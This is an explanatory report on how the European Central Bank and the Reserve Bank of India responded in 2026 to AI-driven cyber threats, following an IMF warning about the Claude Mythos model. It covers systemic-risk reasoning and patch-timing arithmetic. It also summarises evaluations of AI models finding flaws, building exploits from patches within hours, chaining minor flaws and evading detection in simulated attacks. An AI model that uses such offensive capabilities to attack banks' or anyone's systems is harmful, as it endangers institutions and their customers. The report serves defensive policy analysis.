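# What the European Central Bank and the Reserve Bank of India did about AI-driven cyberattacks around the IMF's May 2026 warning

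## The IMF's warning and where the two central banks stood in May 2026

On 7 May 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system for some 190 member states, warned in a blog post that cyberattacks driven by artificial intelligence (AI) could destabilise that system. The post, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), used Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos) as its main example. Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic had released it in April to selected organisations only.

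About 8 May, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that the ECB was studying defences against attacks powered by Mythos but was at a disadvantage without access to the model, according to a Business Times story in Ground News' *ECB is studying defences against Mythos-powered attacks, Lagarde says*. On 11 May, the Indian magazine Outlook Business covered the IMF's warning and added that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) "mandates stronger cyber frameworks", but it did not cite a specific order, circular or rule.

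Both central banks had begun work on Mythos in April, before the IMF issued its warning in May, so the warning did not prompt them to start.

### The terms and the two supervisors

Four terms from computer security recur in all these institutions' documents. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw; the software's maker has to write it, and then every bank that runs the software has to install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists and the maker has had zero days to write one.

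The ECB is the euro area's central bank and directly supervises its largest banks, which EU law calls significant institutions. There are 111 of them, according to The Star's *ECB hosts online meeting on AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026). A joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff handles the day-to-day supervision of each one, and national authorities supervise the smaller banks.

The RBI regulates a wider variety of firms than the ECB does. They include India's commercial banks, among them small finance banks, which lend mainly to small borrowers, and payments banks, which take deposits but do not lend. The RBI also regulates finance companies and payment operators that are not banks. It can write binding rules for these firms itself. In *Payments Banks* (2026), one of its sets of cybersecurity rules, the RBI cites Sections 27 and 35-A of the Banking Regulation Act of 1949 as its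 authority. The ECB mostly applies digital security rules that EU legislators wrote.

The IMF can advise governments and central banks, and it periodically examines their financial systems, but it does not supervise banks. Its May post was not binding.

### April and May 2026 in order

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, a restricted programme that gave chosen organisations access to the model for defensive work. Francesco Canepa of Reuters reported on 15 April that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting within days of the announcement. Canepa also reported that ECB supervisors were gathering information about the model and planned to ask banks how well prepared they were. The supervisors intended to do this through their regular dialogue with bank staff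 and had not scheduled a special meeting with top management.

That report rested on one anonymous source, and an ECB spokesperson declined to comment, but later events bear it out. The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks* reports that in mid-May Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, publicly urged banks to act. On 27 May, Reuters wrote that the ECB had been questioning banks for weeks.

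The RBI was at a similar stage by 22 April. Three people familiar with its thinking told Manikandan and Gopakumar, also of Reuters, that it was talking to foreign regulators, Indian lenders and government officials. They said its staff had consulted the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England over the previous fortnight. India's finance and information technology ministers then met the banks, according to *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) from the state broadcaster's News On AIR.

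The RBI's first formal step was an advisory to commercial banks. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026), a guide for firms that have to comply, dates it to 27 April, ten days before the IMF's post. Outlook Business probably meant this advisory when it referred to a mandate, since the RBI did not issue its binding cybersecurity rules until 31 July.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
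|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and Project Glasswing | Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* |
| 15 April | Reuters reports that ECB supervisors are preparing to question banks | Canepa |
| 22 April | Reuters reports the RBI's talks with foreign regulators, lenders and government | Manikandan and Gopakumar |
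| By 24 April | Indian ministers meet banks about the threat | News On AIR |
| 27 April | RBI sends its advisory to commercial banks | KPMG |
| 7 May | IMF publishes its warning | IMF |
| About 8 May | Lagarde says the ECB is studying defences | Ground News |
| 11 May | Indian press reports an RBI mandate | Outlook Business |
| 26 May | ECB holds an online meeting with banks | The Star |
| 27 May | ECB Vice President Luis de Guindos calls on banks to spend more on security | Reuters |

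The IMF had already spoken about the risk before 7 May. In an interview with the American broadcaster CBS on 12 April, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that the global financial system was not ready for the cyber threats that AI posed, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026). The interview came three days before the first report about the ECB, so someone in Frankfurt or Mumbai may have taken note of it. But the American meeting with bank chiefs came earlier still, and the simplest explanation for all these events is that everyone was reacting to Anthropic's announcement of 7 April. In May, the IMF added an argument about why a computer security problem should worry people whose business is financial stability.

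### From a software flaw to a fire sale

Finding a serious flaw in mature software has traditionally taken rare expertise and a lot of time. The IMF argued that advanced models dramatically reduce the need for both, and that even a non-expert with access to Mythos could find and exploit flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers. Defenders do not automatically gain as much speed. A model may find and exploit a flaw before the software's maker has written a patch, and well before every bank has tested and installed one.

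This becomes a problem for the financial system because banks run the same operating systems, rent computing power from the same few cloud companies and send payments over the same networks. A flaw in a shared component is present in every bank that uses it, so an attacker with one working exploit can try it on all of them. For this reason the IMF described cyber risk as increasingly a matter of correlated failures, in which many institutions fail at once because they share a component or a supplier.

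A small example dates from 2023, when criminals attacked a cloud provider with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and 60 American credit unions suffered outages at the same time. The IMF reported the attack in *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024), two years before Mythos. In its May post the IMF also pointed out that banks rely on the same digital foundations as energy companies, telecommunications and public services, so an attack can spread from one sector to another.

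If many banks go offline at once, payments stop arriving. A company or bank that was counting on that money must find cash elsewhere the same day. It can be solvent and still unable to pay, which is called a liquidity strain. Lenders who cannot tell which bank the attackers will reach next hold on to their cash, which makes borrowing harder for everyone. Institutions then sell securities in a hurry, known as a fire sale, and prices fall. This reduces the value of the same securities held by banks that were not attacked, so an outage at some banks could raise doubts about the solvency of others.

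The IMF named these effects but did not estimate the probability or size of any of them. There is partial evidence for the middle of the chain. In their June note, Adrian and colleagues cite two operational failures that spilled into core markets: the February 2025 outage of TARGET, the euro area's system for settling payments and securities, and a 2023 technical fault in the Bank of England's system for large payments. Neither was a cyberattack, and the note does not claim that either led to fire sales.

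The evidence that cyberattacks could cause a loss of confidence comes from scenarios rather than past cases. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, warned that large cyber disruptions could cause runs on firms or countries that the public thinks are less secure. Euronext's *ECB tells banks bolster AI cyber defences peers take lighter approach* describes the board's scenarios, which range from a slow loss of trust in smaller banks to coordinated attacks on payment and settlement systems.

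Some press coverage went beyond the IMF's claim. City AM's headline was *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*, whereas the IMF wrote that extreme losses "could trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets".

### Why correlation matters more than the average

A made-up example shows how correlation affects the risk. Suppose a country has 100 banks, each with a 2% chance of a severe outage in any one year. The expected number of outages is two a year, whether or not the outages are correlated.

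Suppose first that the outages are independent, because each bank has its own software and its own flaws. By the binomial formula, the chance that ten or more of the 100 banks have an outage in the same year is the sum, for every k from 10 to 100, of C(100, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of 100. That chance is about 0.000034, so a country could expect such a year roughly once in 29,000 years.

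Now suppose that all 100 banks run the same component with the same flaw, and that each year there is a 2% chance that somebody uses the flaw to take all of them down. Each bank still has a 2% chance of an outage, and the expected number of outages is still two. But the chance of ten or more outages is now 2%, nearly 600 times as high as before, and when that happens all 100 banks go down.

Real banking systems lie somewhere between these cases. Banks do not all run identical software, and some would patch in time or contain the damage. But even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that many banks fail together. If a tenth of each bank's risk comes from the common flaw (0.2 percentage points out of the 2), the chance of ten or more failures is about 0.2%, almost sixty times the figure for independent banks.

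Supervisors can't tell which version of the example is true by examining the 100 banks one at a time, because each bank has a 2% risk in every version. Past experience is also a poor guide. With independent failures, about 87 years in 100 bring at least one outage, so everyone has practice in dealing with them, but with a single shared flaw, 98 years in 100 bring none.

### What might hold the risk back

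The IMF named two factors that reduced the risk. Models with advanced cyber abilities were not yet widely available, and closed software written for the financial industry is harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly as more companies trained such models, capabilities spread and leaks occurred.

Adrian and colleagues observe that OpenAI announced cyber models with broadly similar abilities shortly after Mythos appeared. The Banco de España similarly concluded in *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) that even if Mythos turned out to be no better than the alternatives, it would be another step in the steady improvement of the tools available to attackers and legitimate users. On that view, it matters little whether any one model deserves its reputation.

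AI also helps banks defend themselves. They already use it to detect intrusions and fraud, and the IMF expected further gains from using it to find flaws while programmers are still writing the software. Shared software also helps defenders, because fixing one widely used component protects every bank that installs the fix. But these benefits depend on money, staff and management, which some banks lack.

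That unevenness is greater between countries. Emerging and developing economies often have fewer resources for defence, and the IMF thought attackers might single out regions with weaker protection. This matters for India, which the IMF classes as an emerging economy, although the post did not discuss India or the RBI.

The IMF wrote that "defenses will inevitably be breached", so supervisors should care about how far an attack spreads and how fast a bank recovers, as well as about keeping attackers out. It recommended controls that stop an intruder from moving through a network, stress tests built around cyber incidents, oversight by bank boards, and closer information sharing between governments and firms and across borders. In 2024, the IMF had justified public intervention on the economic grounds that a bank may not fully account for the damage its failure does to others, and so may spend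 less on security than the system needs.

### What the IMF added in June and October

Adrian and colleagues made the argument more fully in a note published on 30 June. It carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the IMF's board or management. Mythos, which was central to the May post, appears in a box as an example of a longer trend. Adrian and colleagues mainly argue that AI can threaten financial stability without new kinds of attack, because old kinds can happen faster, more often and against many targets at once.

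The note also separates two risks that the post had run together. Banks may use the same technology, so that one flaw exposes them all. They may also depend on the same provider, whose failure would cut off service to all of them even if their own systems were sound. The distinction matters in practice because a bank can patch its own copy of a program but can do little about an outage at its cloud company. Adrian and colleagues add that both firms and authorities may not fully know where these dependencies lie.

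The note is less reassuring than the post about specialised financial software. It still lists AI's weaker performance against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor, but adds that advanced models can attack old or specialised code in programming languages that few human attackers know, and that institutions in poorer countries often buy such software from small vendors who are slow to issue patches. A custom-built payment system may therefore be harder to break into but remain vulnerable for longer once an attacker finds a flaw. The argument seems right to me, but the note has no data on how the two effects compare.

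The note proposes seven actions for national authorities. Six extend existing work: adding AI-driven attacks to the monitoring of financial stability, overseeing cloud and AI providers as common points of failure, coordinating with other sectors such as energy, collecting faster, more uniform incident reports, cooperating across borders on the evaluation of AI models, and giving supervisors and banks enough specialist staff. The seventh, which would fill a gap in the IMF's own argument, is to extend cyber exercises beyond containment and recovery and simulate what a long outage would do to banks' capital, their access to cash and the prices of their assets. Adrian and colleagues review existing frameworks in the European Union, Britain and the United States, but not India's. They praise the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act as one of the most comprehensive regimes of its kind.

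By the autumn the IMF was regularly listing cyber risk alongside other concerns. In July Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, made international cooperation on cyber defence one of three priorities, along with oversight of AI in trading and lending and better information on how firms use AI. In October Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, summarised the IMF's half-yearly stability report and named three rising risks: cyberattacks, a fall in AI-related share prices and a sharper rise in government bond yields. The two analytical chapters of the report itself, *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026), covered hedge funds and the tokenisation of financial assets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally,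 ranked the danger higher, describing AI-driven cyber risk as the top concern for global financial stability, according to a Reuters report of 31 August, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026).

Vamvakidis and Wu also report that in the IMF's adverse stress scenario, banks holding 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. They give no equivalent figure for a cyberattack, so the last steps of the May argument still had no numbers to support them.

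There was now some evidence for the first step. Adrian and colleagues quote the security company CrowdStrike, which found that activity by attackers using AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, and that intruders needed 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they entered to others in the same network. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but the October figures show a similar trend. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, software makers had almost no time to patch a vulnerability before attackers exploited it in more than 70% of the cases reported in 2026. That was more than double the share in 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days.

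These percentages cover only flaws that attackers actually used, and they do not isolate the effect of AI. The June note charts the same kind of data from 2018 onwards and shows that the interval had been shrinking for years, so much of the pressure on banks to patch quickly predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

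## How AI shortens the time between a flaw and an attack

A patch removes a flaw, but it also helps attackers find that flaw on every unpatched machine. This is why the ECB and the RBI both wanted banks to patch faster. In laboratory tests during 2026, AI cut the time needed to turn a patch into an attack from weeks to hours. Banks still take days or weeks to install a patch because they have to test it first.

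### From a flaw to an installed patch

A well-meaning researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and keeps quiet while the maker writes a patch. By convention, the details become public 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its restricted programme.

Once the maker releases the patch, anyone can compare the old software with the new and work out what was wrong. Specialists call a flaw an N-day when it is public but many users have not fixed it. Meanwhile, the bank tests the patch, because an update that works on a laptop may break a payment system, and then installs it, often in stages. The time between the patch's release and its installation is the patch gap.

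Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to be slow, specialised work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), gives examples. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after the patch came out. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. In 2020 the security company Mandiant looked at 25 such flaws and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. A bank that patched within a month was therefore ahead of many attackers, but not all.

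Patch gaps are long even for software that updates itself. In the Firefox cases that Xiao and colleagues studied, the fix was in the browser's public source code for a median of 19 days before it was released to users. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that automates updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Both are quick compared with large organisations, which often need many weeks or months to install patches.

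### What Mythos did in tests

Anthropic published its own test results on 7 April, the day it announced the model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they put the model on an isolated computer with a program and its source code, asked it to find a vulnerability and left it to work alone. Another copy of the model then checked whether each finding was real and important.

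They report thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity, including some in every major operating system and browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Human contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

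Mythos improved most at writing exploits. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The target was a test version without some of the browser's usual protective layers, so these were not complete attacks on a user's computer. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third of five severity levels.

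Mythos scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times but could not remotely exploit any of the flaws it found. It did write exploits for an attacker who already had an account on the machine, in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. One of Elderson's worries is that AI can build a serious attack this way, from flaws that look minor individually.

The test most relevant to banks used flaws that already had patches. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day to write and cost less than $2,000.

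Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and in April outsiders could check few of them because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and therefore secret. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

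A newer version of Mythos did better a month later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulation no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

In these simulations the attacker starts inside the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. A large bank with staff watching its network around the clock is a harder target than the networks in these tests.

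### Finding flaws and exploiting them

By 22 May, about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software. Anthropic had separately used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, where it rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical, so the 6,202 figure probably greatly overstates the number of serious flaws.

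In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security specialist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Outsiders have had little information. Garrity notes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic published a ledger of its disclosures on 22 May and then did not update it until the project was nearly five months old.

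The research group Epoch AI separates finding flaws from building exploits. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, Epoch's June review found that the jump in building exploits was real and large, roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The gain in finding flaws was unclear, because Glasswing's partners had also started to spend much more on looking for them.

Schneier may well be right about discovery, but that would make little difference to a bank's patching, because an attacker who starts from a published patch does not have to discover the flaw. Building the exploit used to slow that attacker down, and the evidence for Mythos is strongest on that skill.

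### Where newer models stood by late 2026

Other models soon reached the same level. In June, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 for its selected defenders. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored higher than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and that both nearly completed The Last Ones. Mythos 5.1 later met or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests.

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, with stronger safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. Given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model succeeded in every exercise on finding and exploiting flaws, up from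 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded in 52% of the exercises on evading detection and did not break into any fully hardened target.

The safeguards on such models depend on the company controlling access, so they don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos made.

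### Is 30 minutes enough to reverse-engineer a patch?

Elderson told the British newspaper the Financial Times that when a big software provider issues a patch, it seems possible for attackers to reverse-engineer the underlying vulnerability "not in weeks but maybe in 30 minutes" (*ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws*). Bloomberg's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026) reported the interview on 24 May.

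Elderson's other statements were less specific. On 13 May, in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), he said that building attacks from patches used to take weeks and now took "a matter of hours, or even faster". On 3 June, in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026) spoke only of unprecedented speed.

He did not give a source for the 30-minute figure in the interview. In a case The Decoder covered in May, a researcher also took 30 minutes to build an exploit from a patch for React, a popular tool for making websites, using a language model. That case involved only one patch and one skilled person.

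A better test appeared on 8 June, two weeks after the interview. Xiao and colleagues gave several models 18 patches for a component of Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows. They first checked whether a model could make the unpatched software crash on demand while the patched version kept running, which shows that it has located the flaw. Then they checked whether it could build a working exploit. These were the results for Mythos:

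| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Time to first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Flaws located | 14, of which 13 within 40 minutes | 18, all within six hours |
| Working exploits built | 8, the first in just under an hour | 8, at about $2,000 each |

Elderson spoke of reverse-engineering the vulnerability, which means locating the flaw. Taken literally, his figure of 30 minutes fits the easier patches well but is too short for a working exploit. The fastest exploit took almost an hour, and all eight for Firefox took about 12 hours. Mythos produced no exploit for ten of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows patches.

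The test conditions also favored the attacker. The times are the best of three attempts at each patch. The Firefox component ran outside the full browser, and the Windows times exclude about two hours of preprocessing for the whole set of files. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. However, stronger models have come out since.

The evidence therefore best supports Elderson's phrase of 13 May, "a matter of hours". Some coverage gave a much shorter time. The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* says that AI exploits flaws within minutes of a fix's release. It also says that Mythos produced working exploits at the first attempt more than 83% of the time. That figure is probably Mythos's score on CyberGym, a benchmark for vulnerability research, which Adrian and colleagues list as 83.1%.

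The Windows test also supports Elderson's advice that banks immediately fix minor flaws, which they usually leave for a later update. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos located 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. A bank that uses such ratings to decide which fixes can wait is relying on a judgement about how hard the flaws are for human experts to exploit.

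### What this does to a bank's exposure

Attackers' speed matters because a bank is exposed to a newly patched flaw from when attackers build an exploit until the bank installs the patch. If the bank installs the patch first, its exposure is zero.

Suppose a bank installs patches in 30 days. If attackers need 21 days, it is exposed for nine days. If they need one hour, it is exposed for 29 days and 23 hours, more than three times as long, although nothing about the bank has changed. Here are the same sums for faster banks:

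| Attackers need | Bank patches in 30 days | In 7 days | In 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 9 days | None | None |
| 1 hour | 29 days 23 hours | 6 days 23 hours | 23 hours |

When attackers took longer to exploit a flaw, a bank that patched within 21 days was safe from this kind of attack and gained nothing by patching faster. When AI shortens that time, banks can't patch quickly enough to be safe, but each day they cut from patching reduces their exposure by a day.

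A bank's exposure also depends on the number of flaws. If ten serious patches arrive each month and each leaves the bank exposed for nine days, then on an average day three known flaws are open to attack (10 × 9 ÷ 30). If each exposure lasts almost 30 days, the number is about ten. If AI also helps researchers find five times as many flaws, so that 50 patches arrive each month, the number rises to about 50. Software makers have already reported larger batches. Anthropic notes that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

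These calculations assume that an attacker tries every flaw as soon as an exploit exists, which does not happen, and they leave out a bank's other defences. Anthropic recommends measures that work whether or not a particular patch has arrived, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full activity logs.

### The cost of patching faster

Every patch changes a working system, and some changes break things. Suppose 1% of a bank's changes cause an outage. The bank should then expect one outage in a month with 100 changes and five in a month with 500. The chance of a month without any outage falls from about 37% (0.99^100) to under 1% (0.99^500).

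To stay at one outage a month while making 500 changes a month, the bank would have to cut its failure rate from 1% to 0.2%, which normally takes more testing. But testing is the obvious thing to cut when patches are urgent. If less testing raised the failure rate to 2%, the bank would have ten outages a month.

The European Systemic Risk Board's warning on AI describes the same dilemma, according to the security company BullWall. When many critical patches arrive together, testing becomes the bottleneck, and a bank may have to choose between staying exposed and testing less. A bad update can also cause outages at many institutions at once. In his June speech, Elderson recalled the CrowdStrike incident of 2024, when a faulty update to widely used security software crashed computers in many sectors, including finance.

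Banks can soften the trade-off. They can install a patch on a few machines first, make changes easy to reverse and automate routine tests. They can also patch machines that face the internet the same day and leave isolated ones until the weekend. How much of this a bank can do depends on its systems and staff, and many banks have problems with both.

S&P Global (2026) reported in May that many banks still rely on fragmented and sometimes decades-old systems. These are hard to test because few people know how their parts depend on each other. Sergio Ermotti, chief executive of the Swiss bank UBS, said the threat would require a lot of investment in technology and people. Elderson acknowledged that small and medium-sized banks may struggle to find the money, but did not accept this as a reason to do nothing.

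Banks also have to wait for someone to write a patch before they can install it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75 of them. Across all severity levels, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 disclosed findings, about 6%. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should have risen later. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

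Companies patch flaws faster when they are fixing their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool based on one of its public models, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that a bank may be able to repair software it wrote itself more quickly than purchased or open-source components, provided that someone still understands the code.

A spokesperson for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches could become "structurally inadequate".

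### What American banks found

Several large American banks had access to Mythos, so they faced these problems first. In the week of 11 May, Reuters reported that they were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had flagged in their data systems (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Italian site Startmag put the number of weaknesses in the thousands.

The two figures may count different things. An automated scan produces a long list of possible flaws, which shrinks as people remove duplicates and check which flaws an attacker could use. Anthropic's open-source scan produced 23,019 findings of all kinds. By late May, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 as serious, with most of the list still unchecked. The Reuters figure is safer to quote, but neither measures how dangerous the weaknesses were.

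Repairs at this pace carry the outage risk described above. A bank often has to restart a system or take it offline to repair it, and customers may then lose access to payments or accounts. Banks normally do this work during planned maintenance at quiet hours, but that is hard when scores of repairs are urgent and each week of delay increases the risk of attack.

Bank executives were calmer in public than the regulators. Jeremy Barnum, chief financial officer of JPMorgan Chase, told investors in April that the latest models had increased attention, but the bank had been dealing with the same trend for a long time. Robin Vince, who runs BNY Mellon, called the developments "entirely predictable".

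Mythos also helped a partner bank, which Anthropic does not name, detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Criminals had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set it up.

### Attacks and warnings since April 2026

No public source up to early December 2026 documents a case in which attackers used Mythos, or a similar model, to exploit a software flaw and break into a bank. In June Elderson said that no cyber incident of any kind had yet threatened the viability of a major bank or caused a systemic shock. Some incidents had disrupted payments or delayed services, and a few had caused notable losses.

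Criminals have also used AI against banks in other ways. Elderson described a case in which they invented thousands of customers with AI-generated identities and took out loans in their names, which cost the bank millions. He did not name the bank or say when it happened. Faster patching would not have prevented this fraud.

The closest confirmed case to what supervisors fear happened outside banking. In late April a security team published Copy Fail, a flaw that an AI scan had found in about an hour and that affected nearly every version of Linux since 2017. The Decoder reported that within days Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers and flood other websites with traffic. The Decoder's report does not establish that the attackers also used AI.

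Exploiting flaws has become the most common way for attackers to break into systems. The telecoms company Verizon found it in 31% of cases across all sectors in its 2026 report on data breaches, according to the blog Hive Security. That figure does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

There have been far more warnings than incidents, and some warnings gave timeframes. In May, according to The Next Web, Palo Alto Networks said the industry had three to five months before it lost its defensive advantage, and Anthropic expected adversaries to copy Mythos's abilities within six to twelve months. Counted from late May, Palo Alto Networks' period ended between August and October, and no publicly known wave of bank break-ins followed. That is mildly reassuring, but intruders can stay hidden for months and banks do not publish most incidents.

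Supervisors see more than the public does, but the ECB's figures from 2025 onwards are not comparable with earlier ones. The number of cyber incidents that banks reported to the ECB rose sharply up to the end of 2024. Then DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, changed the reporting thresholds, and the ECB now receives fewer reports of cyberattacks. It therefore has little more than a year of consistent data from before Mythos for measuring Mythos's effect.

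## The ECB's inquiry into banks' defences, April to June 2026

The ECB could learn little from incident reports about how AI was changing the danger to banks, so it asked the banks. Supervisors began with questions in April 2026, held one large online meeting in May and announced a letter to chief executives in June. Some of this information comes from the ECB's own publications and the rest from press reports, a few of which rely on anonymous sources.

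| Date (2026) | What the ECB did or said | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Supervisors gathered information and prepared questions for banks | One anonymous source |
| Early May | Lagarde said the ECB was studying defences | Press reports of her remark |
| 13 May | Elderson told banks what to change | Interview on the ECB's website |
| 26 May | The ECB held an online meeting with banks | Elderson confirmed the meeting; an anonymous source described its size and aim |
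| 27 May | De Guindos called for more investment | His remarks to reporters |
| 3 June | Elderson announced a letter to chief executives | Speech on the ECB's website |
| 10 June | Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, said no new cyber stress test was planned | Interview on the ECB's website |
| 17 June | Lagarde said banks had fixed most weaknesses from an earlier test | Press reports of her speech |

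Lagarde's remark about studying defences most likely referred to this work, not to a separate technical project. The ECB did not have Mythos, so it could not test the model against a bank's systems.

### Questions through the usual channels

The ECB left Mythos to the staff who already talk to banks, while other authorities reacted more publicly. Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model* lists several of them. Canadian officials discussed the model with bank executives at a cybersecurity meeting on 10 April. In Britain, two ministers sent businesses an open letter on 15 April, and the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that week that central banks and regulators had to understand the model quickly.

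That choice made some sense because technology risk was already one of the ECB's top priorities for 2026 to 2028, so it was on the joint supervisory teams' agenda. Each team also knows its own bank and can ask about a particular payment platform or supplier. But a supervisor who asks a bank whether it is prepared mostly hears the bank's own opinion, and the answers from 111 separate conversations are hard to compare.

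Elderson and Buch both spoke about banks' defences in the following weeks, but neither gave figures from the questioning, such as how many days banks took to install a patch. The Standard briefly mentions Lagarde's remark in early May, but dates it only to "earlier this month" and does not say which defences the ECB was studying.

### What Elderson told banks to change

The ECB's first detailed public statement was Elderson's interview of 13 May in its supervision newsletter. The interview is mostly about banking rules, but near the end Elderson calls Mythos "a game-changer in cybersecurity" for three reasons. It can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, much faster and on a much larger scale than earlier tools. It can quickly combine seemingly minor flaws into a serious attack, which used to take a team of experts several days. It can also turn a patch into an attack very quickly.

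Elderson qualified this judgement with the words "on the basis of our current understanding". He had to rely on other people's accounts of the model, and the evidence was stronger for its ability to build attacks than for its ability to find flaws.

He then asked banks to do four things:

- search harder for vulnerabilities, including minor ones, with the AI tools they already had
- fix minor vulnerabilities right away, instead of leaving them for a later round of updates
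- revise their plans for keeping services running, because severe disruptions had become more likely, including attacks on the infrastructure that banks depend on
- learn from public cybersecurity bodies, such as the EU's CERT-EU, and from the changing priorities of banks that had access to Mythos

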